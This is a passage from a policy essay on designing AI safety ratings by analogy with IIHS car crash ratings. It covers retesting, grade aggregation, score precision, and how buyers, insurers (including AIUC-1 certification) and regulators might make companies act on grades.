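The third option, retesting after a material change, avoids unnecessary tests. But someone has to decide which changes are material, and a company that expects a worse grade will be tempted to call its changes minor. Raters should define material changes in advance, and could include new models, further training, changes to filters or default instructions, and new abilities such as web browsing. The definition should also depend on what the rating measures. New instructions about voting advice would justify repeating a voting test, but probably not a test of whether the model helps people make weapons.

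Raters also need a way to detect changes that companies don't report. They could run a small set of secret questions every week and repeat the full test if the results shifted. For example, if a model refused 95% of 200 harmful requests last month but 85% this month, chance alone would be unlikely to produce that drop. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics. The same approach would suit other subjects where answers change quickly.

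The best system would probably use all of these remedies. Raters would label every grade, retest after a material change, and let a grade lapse after about six months unless they renewed it. They should keep lapsed grades in a public history, since otherwise a company could get rid of a bad grade just by waiting.

### Averages, weakest links and demerits

Most ratings combine several results into one grade, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the tests. Suppose an AI company gets a B (3.0) in five of the Future of Life Institute's six domains and an F (0) in the other. The institute averages domain grades, so the company scores 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, a C+. If the weakest domain decided the grade, the company would get an F.

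The IIHS demerit system falls between these rules. A system graded poor for safety features is rated poor overall, as it would be if the lowest category grade set the rating, but a system that did badly only on automated lane changes would still be rated good overall.

The next table applies all three rules to the 14 systems that IIHS rated in 2024. For the average, good counts as 3, acceptable as 2, marginal as 1 and poor as 0, and the result is rounded to the nearest grade.

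| Rule | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven categories | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| IIHS demerits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Weakest category decides | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

If the overall grade were an average of the category grades, the Mercedes-Benz system would be rated acceptable even though it has no driver-monitoring camera, because its good grades in the three smaller categories would make up for its failures. If the overall grade were the lowest category grade, Super Cruise would drop from marginal to poor.

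The rules also give companies different incentives. With an average, a company gains as much by raising a B to an A as by raising an F to a D, so it will probably make whichever improvement is easiest. It could publish more documents, for example, and leave a dangerous weakness alone. If the lowest domain grade sets the overall grade, the company has to fix that domain first and gets no credit for progress anywhere else.

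Under a demerit system, a company should start with the failure that carries the most demerits. BMW's system had 65, including 30 for attention reminders and 5 for letting cruise control resume when it shouldn't. Perfect reminders would reduce the total to 35 and raise the rating from poor to marginal. Fixing cruise control instead would reduce it only to 60, and the rating would still be poor.

Grading a company by its weakest domain is attractive for AI because one failure can be enough for a disaster. A good whistleblower policy doesn't make up for a model that helps people build biological weapons. But the rule works badly on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, because existential safety is the lowest of every company's latest grades, or tied for lowest. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral,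 although Meta's overall score is four times as high.

The rule also amplifies grading errors. Suppose a company deserves a B in all six domains, but the reviewers' grades contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average of the six grades would usually be close to 3.0, but the lowest would be about 2.6 on average, a C+. The company would lose a grade or more because reviewers were too harsh in at least one domain.

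A rater could instead keep the average but cap it when a company fails in a critical domain. For example, an F for existential safety could limit a company to a D overall. In the latest index, this cap would have lowered only Meta's grade, from D+ to D, because the other five companies that failed that domain already had lower grades. The rater would still have to justify which domains it treated as critical.

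### Letter grades and precise scores

A rater also has to decide how precisely to report the result. The systems rated poor by IIHS range from 50 demerits, for the hands-free system on the Nissan Ariya, to 143, for one of the two systems on the Genesis G90. Anyone who saw only the grades would think the hands-free Ariya system was closer to that Genesis system than to the hands-on Ariya system, which was rated marginal with 45 demerits.

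Economists disagree about whether coarse grades are a mistake. Suppose a rater gives a badge to every car that scores at least 80. A carmaker whose car scores 78 has a strong reason to gain two more points. But one whose car scores 85 could cut costs and let the score slip to 80 without losing the badge, and one whose car scores 50 may not try at all. Coarse grades increase safety only if the extra effort from carmakers just below the line outweighs the lost effort from the others.

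Carmakers seem to aim for the rating thresholds. In the IIHS side crash test, a car's structure earns a good rating if the pillar between the doors ends up at least 12.5 cm from the centerline of the driver's seat. In *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) found that results for this measurement and for rib injuries clustered just on the better side of the thresholds.

A working paper from Brandeis University estimates what would happen if buyers saw a precise crash score instead of the IIHS Top Safety Pick badge. The score comes from comparing crash-test measurements with records of driver deaths, adjusting for vehicle age and changes in road conditions.

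Liu and colleagues also had to allow for careful drivers choosing cars with badges. Two cars on either side of the threshold for a badge can be almost equally safe, so if fewer people die in the one with the badge, the drivers are probably the reason. Using this idea, they estimated that the way drivers of badged cars drove made them about 22% less likely to die, and they removed that effect from the score.

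Vehicles with the badge varied a lot in safety. Every three months, about 7.9 drivers died per million vehicles with a badge, compared with 10.0 per million without one. But among the vehicles with badges, the predicted rate was 5.5 for the safest and above 8.5 for a quarter of them.

The researchers then used American sales from 2013 to 2017 to estimate how much buyers valued a badge, and simulated what people would buy if they saw the precise score. In the simulation, some badged cars lost up to half their sales, and some cars without badges gained as much.

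| Change to the rating | Estimated fall in deaths |
|---|---|
| Precise score, car prices unchanged | 7.4% |
| Precise score, car prices adjust | 5.2% |
| Badge for the same share of vehicles, but based on the precise score | 3.8% |

The 7.4% represents about 1,850 lives a year in the United States, once newer cars have replaced those already on the road. The benefit shrinks when carmakers cut the prices of cars that turn out to be less safe, because some people buy them anyway.

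The finding about the better badge may be the most useful one for other raters. This badge would achieve about half the benefit of the precise score without giving buyers any finer information. The current badge requires a car to pass a series of thresholds, so a car that is excellent in most respects can fail to earn it because of one weakness, while a less safe car that barely passes everything gets it. This is evidence against letting the weakest result decide the grade, at least where strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another.

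These estimates assume that carmakers wouldn't change their designs. If they made cars less safe once the badge was gone, some of the benefit would disappear. Liu and colleagues calculate that badged cars would have to lose 23.6% of their safety advantage over other cars to cancel out the benefit, which they think is implausibly large. They also found that the profit from a better safety rating varied widely between vehicles, from $17 million to $128 million for the middle half of them. One threshold is therefore unlikely to give every carmaker the right incentive.

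The case for precise scores is good but not conclusive. The simulation assumes that buyers would give a number as much attention as a badge. Liu and colleagues cite some research suggesting that simple grades are easier to notice, and other research suggesting they discourage people from looking at the details.

AI raters also lack the evidence that made the precise crash score possible. Liu and colleagues used deaths to work out how much each measurement mattered. The Future of Life Institute's scores are averages of experts' opinions. Nobody knows how much less harm to expect from a company that scores 2.3 than from one that scores 2.2, and adding decimal places wouldn't change that.

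Letter grades can still mislead more than the scores behind them. OpenAI fell slightly in the latest index and got the same C as Google DeepMind, whose score was still 0.27 lower. The institute sensibly publishes the scores beside the letters. It could also publish how much the reviewers' scores differed, so readers could tell which differences between companies to ignore.

Test-based ratings can be more precise because raters can count failures. A rater can report that a model gave harmful answers to 3% of requests, with a likely range of 2% to 4%, and converting this to a B would lose information. A simple pass mark is still useful where some failures are unacceptable and companies already know how to prevent them, as with FAR.AI's minimum standard for common jailbreaks. Raters could require every model to pass that standard and also publish precise results, so that companies that pass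 still have a reason to improve.

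## What makes companies act on a rating: buyers, insurers and regulators

Even a precise and accurate grade does little good if companies can ignore it. Buyers can pressure a company by choosing a better-rated product. Insurers can charge more to cover a badly rated product or refuse to cover it, and regulators can require a minimum grade.

### What a good grade does for car sales

IIHS has tried to measure how buyers respond by asking car dealers. On May 16, 2013, it published small overlap crash results for 13 small SUVs. The Subaru Forester was the first vehicle to get top ratings in every part of the test, and the Jeep Patriot got a poor rating. *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports what 275 Subaru dealers and 275 Jeep dealers said in telephone interviews one to two months later. Nearly all of them gave sales figures, and subtracting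 Forester sales from the Subaru total and Patriot sales from the Jeep total gives the figures for each brand's other models.

| | Sales in the week before | Sales in the week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,422 | +14% |
| Other Subaru models | 2,727 | 2,975 | +9% |
| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 419 | −2% |
| Other Jeep models | 1,888 | 1,906 | +1% |

The rating may not explain all of the 14% rise in Forester sales, because the week after the announcement included the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, when many dealers hold sales. Sales of other Subaru models, which had no new rating, rose 9%. If Forester sales had risen by the same percentage, the dealers would have sold about 1,356 Foresters, so the rating might account for only 66 extra cars, or one for every four dealers. The effect could be larger, because a good result for one model may have attracted people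 to the whole brand. Jeep dealers had the same holiday and saw almost no increase, so the holiday may not explain all of Subaru's gain.

The survey has other weaknesses. It compares single weeks, and 22% of the Jeep dealers interviewers reached refused to take part, compared with 6% of the Subaru dealers. IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings matter, paid for the research. An earlier survey, described in IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), found a 41% rise in sales of the Volvo S60 after a good result, but it included no dealers from a competing brand.

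The Patriot's result may be more useful to AI raters than the Forester's. A sales drop of seven cars could easily be chance, and only 14 of the 275 Jeep dealers said any customer had second thoughts because of the crash tests. Buyers seem to have responded to the good grade but not the poor one, at least in the short run. If AI customers behave similarly, a developer at the bottom of a leaderboard would lose few customers over its rating, even though its safeguards need the most work.

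Duong and Scott (2025) give a more reliable estimate of what a good rating is worth in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association. They use the fact that IIHS regularly changes the requirements for its Top Safety Pick award, so a car with the same test results can win in one year and not in another. For example, one test didn't count towards the award in 2018, but in 2019 a car needed at least an acceptable result on it to win.

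Duong and Scott compared registrations of new cars in Texas cities from 2014 to 2019, holding each car's results on eight tests constant. They found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would increase an average model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.67%. They also checked whether cars sold better if they would have won under an earlier year's rules. They found no clear effect, which suggests that the increase came from the current award.

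The estimate comes from a single state, and it includes the effect of advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote the awards. The advertising makes it harder to tell how much buyers care about safety, but it matters much less for explaining why carmakers act. A carmaker that expects 11% more sales has a reason to redesign its car whether buyers learned of the award from the IIHS website or a television commercial.

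### Safeguard grades don't count towards the award

Carmakers have no such reason to improve their driver-assistance safeguards. The 2026 criteria published by IIHS (2026) cover the following:

| Test | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ |
|---|---|---|
| Small overlap front, moderate overlap front and side crashes | Good in all three | Good in all three |
| Headlights | Acceptable or good | Acceptable or good |
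| Preventing crashes with pedestrians | Acceptable or good | Good |
| Preventing crashes with other vehicles | Not required | Acceptable or good |
| Partial automation safeguards | Not required | Not required |

A car can therefore win an award even if its automation does little to keep the driver attentive. The Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in both fatal BlueCruise crashes that NTSB investigated, is a 2026 Top Safety Pick. The award may accurately reflect how well the car protects people in a crash, but a buyer could easily take it as a judgment on the whole car.

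IIHS doesn't appear to have published any safeguard ratings since the 14 it released in March 2024. Some of the 11 systems rated poor may have improved since then, but buyers can't tell from the grades, and a carmaker that fixed its system has received no public credit.

A test can influence carmakers before it counts towards the award. IIHS introduced its newer test of vehicle-to-vehicle crash prevention in 2025 without requiring it for the award. More than 70% of the 85 models it tested that year earned an acceptable or good rating, and the share has since risen to more than 77%. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* gives the example of the Mazda CX-5, which went from poor to good when Mazda redesigned it for 2026. But IIHS was retesting cars every year and carmakers could guess that the test would soon count, neither of which has been true of the safeguard ratings.

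IIHS may have good reasons to wait before requiring a good safeguard grade for its award. Many cars have no partial automation, and the requirement could suggest that buyers should want a feature that IIHS has not found to prevent crashes. A simple alternative would be to withhold the award from any car that offers partial automation with poor safeguards. Euro NCAP already does something similar by basing some of the points in its star rating on driver engagement.

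AI safeguard grades could have the same problem. If customers choose a model from a coding ranking, a safeguard grade on another website may not affect their choice. Raters could try to get their grades included in the rankings customers already use. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes a safety index alongside its comparisons of AI models.

### Buyers who are not the ones at risk

A crash grade appeals to buyers partly because they and their families will be in the car. But even car buyers can make themselves safer at other people's expense by choosing a heavier car. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raises the risk of death in a two-car collision by about 31%.

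IIHS's front crash tests use a barrier, so a car gets no credit for being heavy. Counting weight would make the grades more accurate for the buyer, but it could make the roads more dangerous. In Duong and Scott's simulation of this change, buyers choose cars 7 pounds heavier for every 100-pound rise in the average weight of cars on the road. They put the immediate cost in traffic deaths at up to $215 million. This figure is very rough because it depends on how much safer award-winning cars are, and one of their estimates implies that those cars have a 160% lower risk of death, which is impossible. Still, they are probably right that buyers would choose heavier cars if IIHS rewarded weight.

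AI buyers are often even less exposed to the harm. A company buying an AI agent for its accounts department will care whether the agent deletes files or leaks customer data, because the company would suffer much of the damage. It gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent. A chemical company might even prefer a model with weaker filters, since strong ones sometimes block its own chemists. Buyers are therefore more likely to act on Gray Swan's reward-hacking scores than on FAR.AI's ranking of safeguards against misuse. Parents choosing a chatbot are more like car buyers, because the grade covers risks to their own child.

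Some AI developers have few customers. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling its systems. A bad grade could still worry its investors or the people it wants to hire, but the company would lose hardly any sales.

Opinion polls are more encouraging. Beinsure's *86% of Americans back independent AI safety standards* (2026) also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 81% of Americans put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation. But people can want safety standards for everyone and still choose the chatbot that refuses them least. In 2010, 86% of licensed drivers said that safety was very important when buying a car. For cars, we also have sales data showing that at least some drivers acted on that view.

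Nobody appears to have produced similar data for AI. To produce it, a rater could copy Duong and Scott's method by giving a badge to models that meet certain requirements, raising the requirements each year, and checking whether models with the same test results lose customers when they lose the badge.

### Whether a grade changes what insurers charge

There is little sign that insurers directly give discounts for good crash ratings, even though they fund IIHS. An insurer can price a model from past claims, which HLDI collects and which reflect repair costs and theft as well as injuries. A crash rating covers only part of what the insurer pays for. Suppose $200 of a $1,500 premium is for injuries to people in the car. If a better-rated car reduced those injury claims by a quarter, the fair discount would be $50, or about 3%, and few people would choose a different car for that. Car insurers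 seem to have influenced design mainly by paying for tests and publicizing the results.

People who want insurance to make AI safer often hope that prices will provide more of the incentive. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) interviewed Rune Kvist, head of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that tests and insures AI agents. Kvist compared its approach to the lower premiums that drivers get for airbags and anti-lock brakes. The comparison is fair for a particular safeguard, but it doesn't show that an overall grade would have the same effect.

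### Insurers are pulling back from AI

Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover over an allegation alone.

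More insurers have since sought to exclude AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January. In July it confirmed that it was drafting another for AI agents.

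Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Many older policies still cover AI by default because they don't mention it. CSIS cites an estimate from AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from this kind of coverage, which insurers have not priced. A company with this coverage pays the same premium regardless of its AI agent's safeguards.

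Insurers have three main reasons for caution:

- They can't predict the size of a claim. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion.
- One fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally works because most customers don't have a fire in the same week.
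- They often don't know which AI models a customer uses, or whether the precautions it describes exist.

Ratings could help most with the last of these. If an insurer knew which model a customer used, it could learn something about the risk from a good test-based rating. Auditors could check that the customer had switched on the safeguards. But neither ratings nor audits would stop one fault from affecting thousands of companies, and a rating that led everyone to choose the same top-rated model could make such an event more costly.

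*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should reward good practice instead of excluding AI from coverage. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* points out that insurers can't reward good practice effectively until they can model the risk, and so far they have few claims to learn from.

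Some smaller insurers already sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that Cowbell began selling a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in November as the standard exclusions spread. Munich Re will pay out if an AI system's accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target. That comes closest to insurance that depends on a measured result, but the result is how well the system does its job, not how well it resists misuse.

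Customers who buy this cover could put indirect pressure on AI developers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims, so the customer or its insurer bears most of any large loss. If insurers charged more to cover agents built on models with weaker safeguards, customers would have a reason to switch models, which would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards. Insurers would first need ratings they trusted enough to base prices on.

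### What AIUC-1 certification is worth

AIUC has written its own standard, AIUC-1, for this purpose. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear describes how it works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, including privacy, security and reliability. AIUC attacks the working product with thousands of simulated incidents, and an accredited auditor reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

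Certification can be quick. Companies that build on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work on the tests. This may be because ElevenLabs had already done most of the work. If so, an insurer should give most of the credit to the platform, and learns little from the certification about how careful Immobiliare.it is.

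There is some evidence that the certificate affects insurance cover. ElevenLabs says the certificate makes insurance available for mistakes such as an agent giving a customer false information. The evidence on price is weaker. Goldman reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe a system was, and Kvist thought that certified systems could get better terms, but those were a startup's plans in July 2025. There doesn't seem to be any public evidence that a certified agent costs less to insure than a similar uncertified one, or that an agent that passes easily costs less to insure than one that barely passes.

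AIUC may find it hard to produce that evidence by itself. If it insures only agents that pass its tests, it will have no claims from uncertified agents for comparison. An insurer that covered both certified and uncertified agents could publish claim rates for each group, adjusted for how much customers used the agents.

The strongest criticism of AIUC-1 is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and which of its products to submit, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008.

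AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays, since it works with other insurers. Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 from certifying and insuring an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million claim. If AIUC pays the whole claim, its expected loss is $50,000, so it should turn the agent down. If its partners pay 90%, AIUC's expected loss is only $5,000, so it expects to profit from accepting the agent. AIUC could make its argument much more convincing by publishing its share of the losses.

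Even an insurer that pays every claim in full has a limited interest in preventing catastrophes. If its policy were capped at $50 million, it would pay 0.5% of the cost of a $10 billion disaster. It would also pay nothing for harms that nobody could trace to its customer.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. CSIS cites a 2025 study by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and security scholar Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little of policyholders and rarely checked compliance. CSIS argues that AI insurance could do better with shared incident data and licensed outside verifiers. That is plausible, but both would have to be in place before the market matured, and cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

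### Ratings above the legal minimum

Regulators can force every company to meet a standard, including those whose customers and insurers don't care about it. In the car industry, ratings have often been useful because their criteria are stricter than the law. IIHS introduced its roof strength test in 2009, the same year the government published a stricter version of its own roof rule. A roof had to withstand a force of at least four times the vehicle's weight to earn a good rating. Schumacher and colleagues say that a roof that only just met the federal rule would have rated at the low end of marginal.

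The federal rule on roof strength is weaker than the standard IIHS set for a good rating, although IIHS gave the similarity of the two as one reason for retiring its roof test. The federal rule requires the roofs of most passenger vehicles to withstand three times the vehicle's weight, so a carmaker could legally let its roofs become weaker than IIHS used to demand. Nothing suggests that carmakers are doing this, but IIHS no longer runs a roof test that would catch it.

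A low legal minimum and a demanding rating can work well together, because the law deals with the worst products and the rating gives better companies a reason to go further. For AI, a government could require something like FAR.AI's minimum standard, which covers attacks that competitors already stop, and leave finer comparisons to raters.

### What AI laws ask of outside raters

Governments have so far given AI ratings very little legal weight. Where they involve outsiders, they generally want them to verify a company's practices rather than publish a grade.

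| Measure | Status | Role for outside assessors |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2026 | The European Commission may appoint experts to test models |
| US pre-release framework | Ordered in June 2026 | None made public |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers |
| California's SB 813 | Failed this session | Meeting an accredited body's standards would have shielded developers from lawsuits |
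| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Certification helps a company in court but isn't a full shield |

The EU's powers over AI companies are the strongest now in force. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing. An F in the AI Safety Index has no legal effect, but it could give officials a reason to look more closely at a company.

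European law gives insurers less help. The EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so victims still depend mainly on national law. CSIS reports that the EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers' customers therefore can't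 tell what a model has to pass, or whether a good independent assessment would help.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would give outsiders a much larger role. Under the act, licensed verifiers would audit developers' risk management and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut can approve up to five verifiers in its pilot, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. None of these plans depends on comparing companies, so they could produce a list of certified developers without showing which was safest.

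AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these plans. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also has money at stake. This would be better than paying a verifier who loses nothing by being wrong. But insurers have offered OpenAI only about $300 million of cover for AI risks, and the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers may compete by asking fewer questions. A government could both require insurance and have a public body assign the verifiers.

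Governments can also use ratings when they buy AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that agencies require audits before buying AI systems, especially for health and defense, and specify the level of assurance and who may do the audits. They also want government contracts to require leading AI developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Procurement has an advantage over ordinary customer pressure because a government has reason to care about people who never use the product. Procurement rules won't affect developers that don't sell to governments, and Brundage and colleagues expect that regulators may eventually have to require audits more widely.

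### The cost of relying on a grade

Giving a grade more weight also gives companies more reason to game it. Suppose a developer can earn a top grade by spending either $50 million on better safeguards or $5 million on preparing just for the test. If the grade brings in $2 million in sales, neither is worth the money. If a government contract raises the grade's value to $20 million, only gaming is worth it. At $100 million, better safeguards are worth it too, but gaming is still more profitable unless the rater is likely to catch it. Raters should have random tests, secret questions and real penalties in place before a government attaches large rewards to their grades.

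A law can also keep a poor test in use. IIHS can change its award criteria every year, but Duong and Scott still had to allow for the possibility that carmakers lobby over the changes. If a legislature writes an AI test into law, changing it could take years. Companies that have paid to pass the old test and verifiers who sell it will have a reason to defend it. Lawmakers can avoid some of this by setting the outcome they want and letting an independent body choose the tests. That body would need protection from the companies it affects, because a weak test could make even a strict law ineffective.

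Legal protection is the riskiest reward for a good rating. Under a plan like SB 813, a mistaken certificate could expose people to an unsafe product and also prevent them from suing over it. Lawsuits are one way the public finds out that a safeguard failed, so without them raters would lose evidence they need to correct their grades. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off. Connecticut's approach is safer because a certified company can still end up in court, where a judge can examine whether it deserved the certificate.

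Procurement is a better place to start. A government that buys an AI system because of its grade can end the contract and choose another supplier if the grade turns out to be wrong. It can also require the supplier to report incidents, which would give the rater data for checking whether better grades go with less harm.
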